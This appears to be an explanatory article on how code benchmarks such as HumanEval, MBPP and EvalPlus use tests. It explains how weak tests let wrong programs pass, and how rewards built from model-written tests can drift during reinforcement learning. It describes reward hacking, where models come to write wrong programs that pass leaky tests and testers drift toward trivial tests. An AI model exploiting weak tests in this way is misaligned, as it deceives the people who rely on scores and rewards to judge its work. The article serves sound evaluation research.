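# Weak human-written tests in code benchmarks and what they hide about verifier drift

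## How code benchmarks and code rewards use tests

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. Each problem comes with tests, which pair an input with its correct output. The model writes a program for each problem, and the program counts as correct if its output matches on every test. HumanEval and MBPP, both from the summer of 2021, are among the most widely used code benchmarks. Each of their problems has only a handful of tests, written by people.

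The same procedure can also train a model. A program that passes its tests earns a reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write similar programs. In some recent methods, a language model also writes the tests. Such a reward can accept more wrong programs as training goes on. Researchers often judge the trained model by its score on a benchmark with human-written tests. How much they can learn from that score depends on how the benchmark and the reward each use their tests.

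### HumanEval and MBPP

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written problems, together with Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT models with extra training on public code. Chen and colleagues wanted hand-written problems because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many existing problems. They knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from a single contest site, Codeforces.

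A HumanEval problem consists of a function signature (the line that gives the function's name and arguments), a docstring (a short description of what the function should do, usually with an example or two), a reference solution and several tests. The model gets the signature and docstring and has to write the rest of the function. One easy problem, `incr_list(l: list)`, is to return a list with every element raised by one. Its docstring gives the example of `[1, 2, 3]` becoming `[2, 3, 4]`, and one line of Python solves it. The 12-billion-parameter Codex passed the tests for this problem in about 90 percent of its attempts. It passed in 17 percent of its attempts on another problem, which was to sum the odd elements in even positions of a list.

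The literature calls HumanEval's tests hidden because the model does not see them while it solves the problem. The term does not imply that the tests are secret, since OpenAI published them with the problems, or that they are thorough. Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.7 tests per problem. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) count an average of 9.6 and a median of 7. Four problems that each check more than a hundred random inputs raise that average, which is 7.3 without them.

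Google Research introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) a month later in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). In-house crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 problems. For each problem, the worker wrote a short description (usually a single sentence), a function that solves it, and three tests. The tests are assert statements, which raise an error if a stated equality does not hold. The only check on the tests at this stage was that the worker's own solution had to pass them. The programs have a median length of five lines.

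One MBPP problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The three asserts check that `check(70)` and `check(23)` return false and that `check(73)` returns true (73 reversed is 37, and twice 37 less one is 73). In the original setup, the model sees all three asserts in its prompt. A function that returned true only for 73 would pass them.

Austin and colleagues tested whether their largest model relied on the asserts shown in its prompt. It solved 58.4 percent of the test problems with three asserts in the prompt, 55.2 percent with one, and 43.2 percent with only the function's name. They took the small difference between one assert and three as a sign that the model was mostly not fitting its programs to the tests. This seems right for that model, which was trained on ordinary text and code, but it may not hold for a model rewarded during training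 for passing tests.

Papers that report MBPP scores don't all use the same problems, so comparing scores requires checking which problems each paper used. Austin and colleagues set aside 500 problems for testing and 374 for fine-tuning, and used the rest for validation and prompt examples. They also separately edited and verified 426 problems by hand. Some later papers use other selections. For example, *CodeChat-Eval* (Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) uses 378 problems.

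### Pass@1 and pass@k

Before these benchmarks, researchers mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This works badly, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs from their model often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. They therefore counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, which together are called a test suite.

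A model that samples its programs at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the probability that a single program passes, averaged over all problems in the benchmark. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs passes. One could estimate it by drawing k programs per problem and looking, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs for each problem (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and compute

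$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of k programs, out of the n, in which every program fails. Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to choose five programs out of ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the formula gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If all ten programs failed on a second problem, its pass@5 would be zero, and the average over the two problems would be 0.46. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83 for the first problem. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, while their own estimator is unbiased.

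Pass@k scores depend heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2 percent with a hundred. Recent papers often report pass@1 from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token and so produces one fixed program per problem. Pass@1 is then the percentage of problems whose program passes. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports pass@1 this way.

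### False passes and false rejections

The c in the formula is a count of programs that pass, which need not be the count of programs that are correct. Suppose the task is to return the mean of a non-empty list of numbers, and a model writes this:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total // len(xs)
```

The double slash is Python's integer division, which rounds down. Suppose a suite of three tests checks that the mean of `[4]` is 4, the mean of `[2, 4]` is 3 and the mean of `[1, 2, 3]` is 2. The function passes all three but is wrong, because it returns 1 for `[1, 2]` instead of 1.5. This is a false pass, a wrong program that a test suite accepts.

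Replacing the double slash with a single one makes the function correct. But suppose the suite has a fourth test, which requires the mean of `[0.1, 0.2, 0.3]` to equal 0.2 exactly. Computers store most decimal fractions as approximations, so the result differs from 0.2 at around the seventeenth decimal place and the test fails. When a correct program fails a test suite like this, it is called a false rejection.

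Some of MBPP's tests could reject correct programs. When Austin and colleagues edited the problems, they found tests that compared decimal fractions for exact equality and tests that required results in a particular order when any order was correct. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, their largest model solved 63 percent with the original wording and 79 percent after editing. Not all of that gain comes from better tests, because more of the edits were to the problem descriptions, many of which had been vague. The 16 points are therefore at most a rough upper estimate of how much the faulty tests lowered the score.

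False passes inflate pass@k more as k grows, because a problem counts as solved if any one of the k programs passes. If all ten programs for a problem are wrong but one passes the tests, pass@1 for that problem is 0.1 and pass@5 is 0.5, although the true value of both is zero.

A suite's false-pass rate is the share of wrong programs that it accepts, and it depends on both the tests and the mistakes in those programs. If every wrong program for the mean problem returned zero, the three-test suite above would catch them all, and its false-pass rate would be 0 percent. If every wrong program rounded down, the same suite would accept them all, and the rate would be 100 percent. Training changes which mistakes a model makes, so it can change the false-pass rate even when the tests stay the same.

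### Tests as a reward

Reinforcement learning from test results uses a test suite to determine the rewards that train a model. The model receives a problem and writes several programs, say eight. A computer runs each program against the suite and assigns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In a common version, the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If two of the eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make those two programs more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The procedure repeats with other problems for hundreds of steps or more. The adjustment depends only on the rewards, so an incorrect program that passes the tests strengthens the tendencies that produced it as much as a correct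 program would.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *ZeroCoder* that most pipelines that train models with test-based rewards rely on human-curated tests or on tests derived from reference solutions, and that both take a lot of manual work. That work is manageable for a benchmark such as HumanEval, which has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, or fewer than 1,300 tests in total. Training requires many more problems. Fan and colleagues use a collection of 5,000, which is not large for the field, and every further problem would need its own test suite. Descriptions of programming tasks are easy to find, but few come with reliable tests, which are laborious to produce.

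A language model can write tests for any problem, using only the compute needed to run it. This allows a setup with two roles, a coder that writes solutions and a tester that writes tests. One model may take both roles in turn, or two models may take one each. A generated-test reward is a reward computed by running the coder's programs against the tester's tests. Some methods hold the tester fixed, and others train it alongside the coder. Fan and colleagues point out that good tests are much rarer than code in the text that models learn from, and that tests a model writes for itself often let wrong programs through. A generated test can also state the wrong expected output, so that correct programs fail it.

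### Verifier drift

Verifier drift occurs when the gap between what the reward accepts and what is correct grows during training. If a generated-test reward wrongly accepts one program in ten at both the start and the end of training, it is noisy but stable.

In an invented example, the coder writes 100 programs early in training, and the reward accepts 40, of which 36 are correct. Later the coder writes another 100, and the reward accepts 80, of which 50 are correct. Someone who watches only the reward sees the success rate double. Ignoring false rejections, the number of correct programs has risen from 36 to 50, and the number of false passes from 4 to 30. The coder has improved, but the reward has also drifted. This can happen without the tests getting worse, because the coder may have moved towards mistakes that the same tests miss.

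"Verifier drift" is not a standard term, and papers describe the problem under several names. Fan and colleagues use a narrower term, "selector drift". Their method chooses which programs to reward by applying a fixed rule to the pattern of passes and failures, and selector drift occurs when that rule becomes less accurate as the coder and the tester change. They measure it as the share of selected programs that fail the official tests. The older terms "reward hacking" and "reward over-optimisation" are broader and cover many cases in which a model gets a high reward but does poorly at what the reward was meant to encourage.

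A HumanEval or MBPP score may not reveal that a generated-test reward has drifted. People wrote the tests in both benchmarks, and those tests stay the same when the tester changes, so they might reveal the drift. But there are few of them, and Liu and colleagues have shown that wrong programs can pass HumanEval's tests. If the wrong programs that the drifted reward accepts also pass the benchmark's tests, the score won't reveal the drift. A coder can also write more correct programs while its reward gets worse, as the invented example shows, and then even a perfect benchmark's score would rise.

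*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming up to the middle of 2026, finds the early code benchmarks saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmarks to distinguish between them. Small models still have room to improve. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters score between 34.1 and 78.0 percent on HumanEval and between 46.0 and 71.2 percent on MBPP, both with enlarged test suites. The three models that Fan and colleagues train with generated tests are this size or smaller, and they pass between 60.3 and 83.6 percent of MBPP before training.

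## Wrong programs that passed HumanEval and MBPP

Liu and colleagues wanted to know how many of the programs that pass HumanEval are correct. They built EvalPlus, a tool that generates hundreds of additional tests for each problem in a benchmark, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+ and later MBPP into MBPP+. A benchmark's original tests are its base tests, and the ones EvalPlus generated are its extra tests. A program has to pass both sets to count as correct on HumanEval+ or MBPP+.

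One of the wrong programs they found is ChatGPT's solution to a HumanEval problem named `common`. The task is to return the unique elements that two lists share, in sorted order. With shorter variable names, the solution is:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the body finds the shared elements and the second sorts them. The last line converts the sorted list to a set and back, perhaps to remove duplicates, although none remain. Python sets don't keep their elements in order, so this step can undo the sorting.

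The function passes HumanEval's tests anyway because of how Python stores small sets. The usual version of Python puts a few small numbers into eight slots, choosing each number's slot by its remainder after division by eight. It then reads the slots in order when it turns the set back into a list. In one of HumanEval's tests, for example, the shared elements are 2, 3 and 4, which go into slots 2, 3 and 4 and come out sorted. One of the extra tests uses the list `[6, 8, 1]` for both inputs. The 8 leaves a remainder of 0 and comes out first, so the function returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

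*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of open code models, reprints this example and attributes the false pass to the shortness of HumanEval's inputs. But a short input whose only shared elements were 1 and 8 would also have exposed the bug, because the function would return them in the wrong order. The test writers happened to choose numbers that hide the bug, and they had no particular reason to choose others.

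### How EvalPlus generates tests

EvalPlus first asks ChatGPT for new test inputs. Each prompt contains the problem's reference solution, a few existing inputs as examples, and an instruction to write, for instance, corner cases or especially difficult inputs in the same format. Three such prompts yield about 30 inputs per problem. ChatGPT can read the reference solution and work out which inputs make sense. This helps with problems that only accept inputs with a certain structure, such as palindromes, which a generator of random strings would almost never produce. But asking ChatGPT for a thousand inputs per problem would have been slow and expensive.

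EvalPlus therefore produces the rest by mutation, making small random changes to existing inputs. It puts ChatGPT's inputs and the base inputs into a pool, picks one at random, changes it, and returns the result to the pool, where later changes can build on it. Numbers go up or down by one, strings lose or repeat a piece, and lists lose, repeat or gain an item, with the same rules applied to the items inside them. EvalPlus also reuses fragments of earlier inputs. Suppose it starts from the `common` test with the lists `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, and a mutation adds an 8 to the second list. The shared elements are now 2, 3 and 8, and ChatGPT's function returns `[8, 2, 3]`. Liu and colleagues generated about 1,000 inputs per problem this way, with a time limit of one hour.

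Some mutated inputs are invalid. For example, when the task is to compute the mean of a non-empty list, mutation can remove items until the list is empty. The problem's description doesn't cover empty lists, so failing a program for how it handles one would be unfair. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues wrote input contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 problems. A contract consists of assert statements about a function's arguments, such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards every input that violates one.

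The remaining inputs still have no expected outputs. EvalPlus gets these through differential testing, which runs the model's solution and the reference solution on the same input and compares the results. By default the two outputs must match exactly, but decimal numbers are allowed a tolerance, usually one millionth, to prevent false rejections caused by rounding.

A program can also fail by being too slow. The original HumanEval allowed three seconds for a problem's whole test suite. Liu and colleagues limited each test to 0.2 seconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer. Some programs that fail on HumanEval+ would therefore return the right answer if they had more time. Examples in Liu and colleagues' presentation of the work include solutions to Fibonacci-like problems that recompute the same values instead of storing them.

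### Errors in HumanEval's reference solutions

Differential testing takes every expected output from the reference solution, so an error in the reference solution becomes an error in the tests. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote the reference solutions for all 164 problems and compared them with the originals on the generated inputs. They found 18 defects in the originals, affecting 11 percent of the problems. Ten were logic errors, five were failures on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were solutions that ran too slowly on reasonably sized inputs.

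One of the errors of logic is in `valid_date`, a function that checks whether a date is possible. The line for the months with 30 days is:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30: return False
```

The function is meant to reject a day below 1 or above 30 in April, June, September and November. But Python gives `and` precedence over `or`, so the month condition applies only to `day < 1`, and `day > 30` is checked in every month. The function therefore rejects every date that falls on the 31st, such as December 31, 1999. Parentheses around the two conditions on the day would fix it.

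This error did little harm in the original HumanEval, since a correct program and the faulty reference solution give the same answers on all the base tests. It would have done more harm in HumanEval+ if Liu and colleagues had generated tests from the faulty solution. A correct program would then have failed any test that used the date December 31, and a program with the same misplaced condition would have passed.

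### How the scores changed

HumanEval+ has an average of 764 tests per problem, with a range of 12 to 1,100, compared with an average of 9.6 in HumanEval. Some papers give a slightly lower average for HumanEval+ because they count only the tests it added to HumanEval. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives 754.

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, the newest of them from 2023, and almost all of their scores fell on the extra tests. The table shows pass@1, in percent, for the four strongest models. The "greedy" columns use one program per problem, so their percentages can be converted into numbers of programs. The "caught" column counts the programs that passed the base tests but failed the extra ones. The "sampled" columns use 200 randomly sampled programs per problem, which Liu and colleagues did not collect for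 GPT-4 because of the cost.

| Model | Greedy, base tests | Greedy, base and extra | Caught | Sampled, base tests | Sampled, base and extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 20 | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 16 | 69.4 | 62.5 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 14 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 7 | 71.6 | 67.0 |

With the base tests alone, GPT-4 appeared to solve 145 of the 164 problems. The extra tests reduced this to 125, so the base tests had accepted about half of its 39 failing programs. Liu and colleagues report in their presentation that the average pass rate across models fell on 156 of the 164 problems, so the false passes weren't confined to a few badly tested ones.

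The effect of false passes on pass@k depends on the model's strength. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, loses 4.4 points on pass@1 (from 32.2 to 27.8 percent) and 8.8 points on pass@100 (from 84.2 to 75.4 percent). ChatGPT loses 6.9 points on pass@1 but only 2.9 on pass@100. A larger k gives a weak model more chances of a false pass, but a strong model will usually write at least one correct program in a hundred attempts, in which case its false passes on that problem don't affect the score.

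Liu and colleagues also found that the extra tests changed the ranking of some models. With greedy decoding, the open models WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama scored no higher than ChatGPT on the base tests, but both beat it on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues take this as a correction of the earlier ranking, but the evidence is weak. WizardCoder led ChatGPT by two problems out of 164. In the sampled results, the order is the same with and without the extra tests, with Phind first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder third. That comparison isn't entirely fair either, because the open models' figures are the best of four sampling temperatures, while ChatGPT ran at only one.

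Larger differences between models seem to remain under the extra tests. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, the largest StarCoder2 model scores about 22 percent higher, in relative terms, than CodeLlama-13B on HumanEval and 17 percent higher on HumanEval+.

Still, the base tests overstate some models' performance more than others'. The extra tests rejected 7 of Phind's programs that had passed the base tests and 16 of ChatGPT's. This matters for detecting verifier drift. Suppose a model scored like Phind early in training and like ChatGPT later. The later version would solve three more problems according to the base tests but six fewer according to the full suite, and someone who saw only the base score would conclude that training had helped.

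### A suite of 16 tests

Running 764 tests on every program takes time, especially with 200 programs per problem, so Liu and colleagues looked for a much smaller suite that would catch nearly as many wrong programs. Their method, test-suite reduction, lists what the full suite achieves and then searches for a small set of tests that achieves all of it. At each step, it picks the test that covers the most remaining items on the list. The result depends on what goes on the list, and they compared three options.

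The first option was code coverage, which requires the reduced suite to run every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision such as an `if` statement.

The second option uses mutation testing, which changes programs, whereas EvalPlus's input generator changes inputs. Mutation testing creates many mutants, which are copies of the reference solution with one small bug each, such as `<` replaced with `≤`. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant fails it, and the reduced suite has to kill every mutant that the full suite kills.

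For the third option, Liu and colleagues used the many wrong programs they already had from the models they had tested, and required the reduced suite to catch every one that the full suite catches. To keep the comparison fair, they left out a model's own programs when they built the suite for judging that model.

Tests chosen because they had caught other models' wrong programs worked better than tests chosen by coverage or by mutants. Of the 20 GPT-4 programs that passed the base tests and failed the extra ones, the suite chosen by coverage caught 4, the suite chosen by mutants caught 9, and the suite chosen by other models' mistakes caught 16. A suite that met all three requirements caught 17. Of StarCoder's 8 such programs, the four suites caught 2, 2, 8 and 8, in the same order. The combined suite, HumanEval+ Mini, averages 16.1 tests per problem, including the base tests, and is 47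 times smaller than the full HumanEval+.

Part of the advantage may come from the number of tests, since the suite based on other models' mistakes has about 13.8 tests per problem and the other two have just over 11. But the coverage suite needed fewer than two tests per problem beyond the base tests to match the full suite's branch coverage. HumanEval's own tests must therefore have already run most of the reachable code, and they still missed the bugs. In `common`, for example, any test runs every line of ChatGPT's function, but the function fails only on certain numbers.

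Mutants resemble real errors more closely but have a similar limitation. A mutant is a correct program with one small change, whereas a model may solve the problem differently and make a mistake that no small change to the reference solution would reproduce. Different models often make the same mistakes, so a test that caught one model's error is likely to catch another's.

The reduced suite is therefore only as good as the collection of mistakes used to build it. A model trained for a long time on a faulty reward might make mistakes that no model in the collection made, and HumanEval+ Mini could miss some that the full suite would catch. The reduced suite also saves only a modest amount of time in ordinary use, because testing normally stops at a program's first failure. EvalPlus reports a speedup of 23 percent or a little more.

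### MBPP+

MBPP needed more repairs than HumanEval. EvalPlus started from the hand-edited subset, which has 427 problems in its released version. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, which reproduces the project's release notes, the team rechecked the problems, dropped the ill-formed ones, and kept 399. They also corrected wrong reference solutions. EvalPlus then raised the average number of tests per problem from 3.1 to 108.5, a factor of 35.

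*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* gives the example of an MBPP task to check whether all dictionaries in a list are empty. One of the tests uses a list containing `{1,2}`, which is a Python set, not a dictionary. The task description allows a program to check only the dictionaries and return true, or to check every item and return false. Adding more tests to such a problem would only have created more disagreement about the right answer.

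In April 2024, EvalPlus removed another 21 problems, which left 378. It said that the original tests for these problems were wrong, and that it had also improved its output checks. It told users to expect scores about four percentage points higher on both the base tests and the full suite. Removing impossible problems could account for nearly all of the increase. A model that solved 70 percent of the 399 problems, but none of the 21, would have solved 73.9 percent of the remaining 378.

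These changes are one reason papers report MBPP scores on different sets of problems. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on another family of open code models, still describes a benchmark of 399 problems, while *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* uses 378. A four-point difference between scores in two papers may therefore not reflect any difference between their models.

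Scores can also depend on whether a paper counts the base tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) finds that a recent version of MBPP+ has an average of 105.4 extra tests per problem, and that the base and extra tests don't overlap on 313 of the 378 problems. A program can therefore pass all the extra tests and fail a base test, so a score on the extra tests alone may be higher than the official MBPP+ score.

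*Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (2025) describes two other attempts to strengthen the benchmarks, HumanEval-ET and MBPP-ET, which each add more than 100 tests per problem. These are different test suites from EvalPlus's HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and their scores are not interchangeable.

### What more tests cannot fix

EvalPlus could easily produce so many tests because HumanEval and MBPP already had a reference solution for every problem, and people checked and repaired those solutions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) shows how much verifiers written by language models also depend on solutions known to be correct. It examines such verifiers, which are pieces of code that accept or reject solutions, for the problems in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Without any prior check, the verifiers rejected 58 to 92 percent of correct solutions. About seven in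 ten ran without trouble but checked for the wrong behaviour. When the researchers kept only verifiers that had first accepted known-correct solutions, the false rejection rate fell to 5 percent or less, and the remaining verifiers still rejected 83 to 100 percent of wrong solutions.

A generated-test reward is most attractive for problems with no known correct solution, where this check is unavailable. The success of EvalPlus is therefore weak evidence that generated tests are reliable in general. ChatGPT supplied inputs for EvalPlus but not the expected outputs, whereas a tester in training has to supply both.

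Adding tests also doesn't change the problems. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* points out that the problems in HumanEval and MBPP exercise only Python's basic built-in features, so more tests can't show whether a model can use other libraries or languages. A model that has memorised correct solutions from its training data will pass the extra tests too.

Some of MBPP's remaining faults are in its problem descriptions. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues note in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* that models need to see MBPP's tests to guess the right function signature, and that the descriptions often don't match the tests well. They rewrote the descriptions to remove ambiguity and judged each program against several sets of tests to allow for more than one reasonable reading.

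HumanEval remains saturated even with more tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 24 HumanEval problems with EvalPlus's tests. The models' first attempts failed 3 to 12 percent of the time. The sample is small, but these rates are far below GPT-4's 24 percent failure rate on the full benchmark. Most of the failures were ordinary slips, such as a loop that stops one number too early.

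The extra tests have also had errors. HumanEval+'s release notes, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, list corrections to the tests, contracts, reference solutions or descriptions of 19 of its 164 problems across four releases, and a later release made further changes. Problem 32, which asks for a root of a polynomial, appears in three of those four. It is hard to check by differential testing because a polynomial can have several roots, and a correct program may return a different one from the reference solution.

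The project also raised the minimum time limit per test from 0.05 seconds to 0.2, later to 0.5, and then to 1 second. At least the first increase was meant to accommodate slow test machines, on which a correct program could run out of time.

Such corrections may explain small differences between published scores. In an example in EvalPlus's documentation, GPT-4 scores 76.8 percent on HumanEval+, which is one more solved problem than in the paper. EvalPlus also corrected three MBPP+ reference solutions in June 2024, including the one for problem 102, and Zhang cites a 2026 error report about the same problem.

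## How a reward made of generated tests drifts

A model that trains on its own tests usually has only programs and tests that may be wrong, and a record of which programs pass which tests. It usually lacks checked reference solutions like those behind EvalPlus.

That record is a table with a row for each of n programs and a column for each of m tests. The table below continues the example of a function that returns the mean of a list. The first program is correct, the second rounds down, and the third returns the first item. The third test is wrong because the tester also rounded down.

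| Program | `mean([4])` is 4 | `mean([2, 4])` is 3 | `mean([1, 2])` is 1 | `mean([1, 2])` is 1.5 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass | fail | pass | 3 |
| Rounds down | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| Returns first item | pass | fail | pass | fail | 2 |

The correct program and the one that rounds down each pass three tests, so we can't tell from their totals which is right. If the tester wrote one more test with the same rounding error, the wrong program would pass four tests and the correct one only three. A reward for the highest total would then train the coder to round down.

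### When counting passed tests works

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out when correct programs can be expected to score higher than incorrect ones. Their method, CURE, trains one model as both coder and tester. At each step the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests per problem.

The analysis compares one correct program with one wrong program. Each generated test is correct with probability $p_u$. The wrong program passes a correct test with probability $p_{01}$ and a wrong test with probability $p_{00}$. The correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one.

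The correct program gains a point on its rival when the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which happens with probability $p_u(1-p_{01})$. It loses a point when the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which happens with probability $(1-p_u)p_{00}$. Otherwise the two programs tie on that test. The correct program's average gain per test is therefore

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

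As the number of tests grows, the probability that the correct program leads approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for positive μ, this probability is at least $1-e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$ after m tests.

Suppose 80 percent of the tests are correct, and a wrong program passes 42 percent of the correct tests and 15 percent of the wrong ones. Then μ is 0.8 × 0.58 − 0.2 × 0.15, or about 0.43. If a coin toss decides ties, one test picks the correct program 72 percent of the time, and 16 tests pick it more than 99 percent of the time. The proven minimum for 16 tests is only 31 percent, so counting can work much better than the formula guarantees.

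Now suppose only 30 percent of the tests are correct, and a wrong program passes 80 percent of the correct tests and 15 percent of the wrong ones. Then μ is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.15, or about −0.05. Selection picks the correct program 48 percent of the time with one test, 33 percent with 16, and about 6 percent with 200. Each further test adds, on average, a little evidence for the wrong program, so more tests make the selection worse.

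Thirty percent is realistic for an untrained tester. On LiveBench, one of CURE's evaluation sets, 28 percent of the tests from the untrained 14-billion-parameter model were correct. But a low share of correct tests doesn't by itself make μ negative. With the other two rates from the first case, μ stays positive as long as more than 21 percent of the tests are correct, because most wrong tests in that case reject both programs and so don't affect the comparison.

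μ can also change sign while the tester stays the same. Suppose 30 percent of the tests are correct and $p_{00}$ is 0.15 throughout. Early in training, wrong programs pass 42 percent of the correct tests, and μ is about 0.07. Later, the coder no longer makes crude mistakes, and its remaining wrong programs pass 80 percent of the correct tests. μ is then −0.05, which means the tests favour wrong programs over correct ones.

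### What the analysis assumes

One assumption is that a correct program fails every wrong test. This holds when each input has exactly one right output, because the correct program returns that output and the wrong test expects a different one. It may not hold when the test's input is invalid or several outputs are acceptable.

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) drops this assumption. It searches for a solution to one problem at a time by revising a set of programs and a set of tests, without training the language model. It assumes that a correct program passes a faulty test with probability 0.1 and a wrong program passes one with probability 0.25. Only the difference between these rates counts against the correct program when totals are compared, so counting looks slightly better than it does in CURE's analysis.

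Wang and colleagues list problems with yes-or-no answers among the cases where counting can fail. A wrong test for such a problem expects the opposite of the right answer, so any program that errs on that input passes it. If the tester's errors are spread evenly over inputs, $p_{00}$ equals $1-p_{01}$, and μ in their formula becomes $(1-p_{01})(2p_u-1)$. For μ to be positive, more than half of the tests must then be correct, compared with 21 percent in the earlier example.

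The most doubtful assumption is that the coder's errors are unrelated to the tester's. The proof treats the tests as independent draws, so their errors average out over many tests. A model samples each test separately, but it may misread the problem the same way each time. If it also misreads the problem that way when it writes programs, the wrong tests will accept the wrong programs.

Suppose the task is to remove every number that occurs more than once in a list, so that `[1, 2, 2, 3]` becomes `[1, 3]`. The model often misreads this as keeping one copy of each number, which gives `[1, 2, 3]`. Say 60 percent of the tests it writes contain this error, and so do 15 percent of its wrong programs. Those programs pass all of the faulty tests, while the other wrong programs fail all of them. Every wrong program passes 42 percent of the correct tests.

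A good average value of μ offers little protection against wrong programs that share the tester's misreading. Averaged over the wrong programs, $p_{00}$ is 0.15 and μ is about 0.14. The correct program passes 40 percent of all tests, while the programs that share the misreading pass 77 percent and the other wrong programs, which are the majority, pass 17 percent. A rule that rewards the highest total will therefore choose the programs that share the misreading.

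### Why agreement is often a good sign

Shared errors may be rare enough for agreement to remain useful. CodeT, a 2022 method for choosing among generated programs, assumes that correct programs give the same outputs while wrong ones often fail differently. Silva and Perera write that CodeT groups programs that pass the same tests, then picks a group that is large and passes many tests. They add that this fails if a group of wrong programs is bigger.

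*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for the idea. Its method also revises programs and tests together without any training. Before the revisions began, programs that passed more tests were more likely to be correct, and so were tests that more programs passed.

This comparison probably makes generated tests look somewhat better than they are, because the tests had already been filtered. CoSPlay has the model work out the expected output for each input several times and keeps the test only if most of the answers agree. This removes many random errors but would not remove a misreading that the model repeats every time. Hu and colleagues added the filter because, by their analysis, judging programs by tests requires more reliable input than judging tests by programs.

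When several programs tie for the most tests passed, CoSPlay runs them on new random inputs and chooses from the largest group whose outputs agree. This step doesn't require knowing the right outputs. An input of `[1, 2]` would separate the correct program in the table above from the one that rounds down. But if most of the tied programs rounded down, CoSPlay would choose one of them.

CodeT and CoSPlay also leave the language model unchanged, so a wrong choice on one problem has no effect on the next. In training, a wrong choice makes the same mistake more likely. Rewarding the largest group of agreeing programs should help the model on problems where most of its programs are correct, but where most share a misreading, it should make that misreading more common. Agreement can therefore be a good guide on average and still do lasting damage on particular kinds of problem.

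A reward made of generated tests can drift because the tests become too easy, because the coder and tester make the same mistakes, or because a fixed rule for choosing programs no longer suits the programs and tests it is applied to.

### Tests that become too easy

A correct test can be nearly useless. For example, all three programs in the table pass the test that the mean of `[4]` is 4. A tester rewarded only for correct tests will tend to write more tests like this, because simple tests are the easiest to get right.

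CURE's reward for the tester also counts the wrong programs that a test catches. CURE treats a program as correct if it passes all of the training problem's ground-truth tests. If every correct program passes the generated test, the tester's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that accepts all 6 and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones earns 7 points. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts 4 wrong ones loses 4 points. A trivial test that accepts all 16 earns nothing.

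Wang and colleagues compared the full reward with a simpler one, which gives a test 1 point if all the correct programs pass it and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps with each. After training with the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2 percent of the correct tests and 14.7 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 36.5 percent and 9.1 percent with the full reward.

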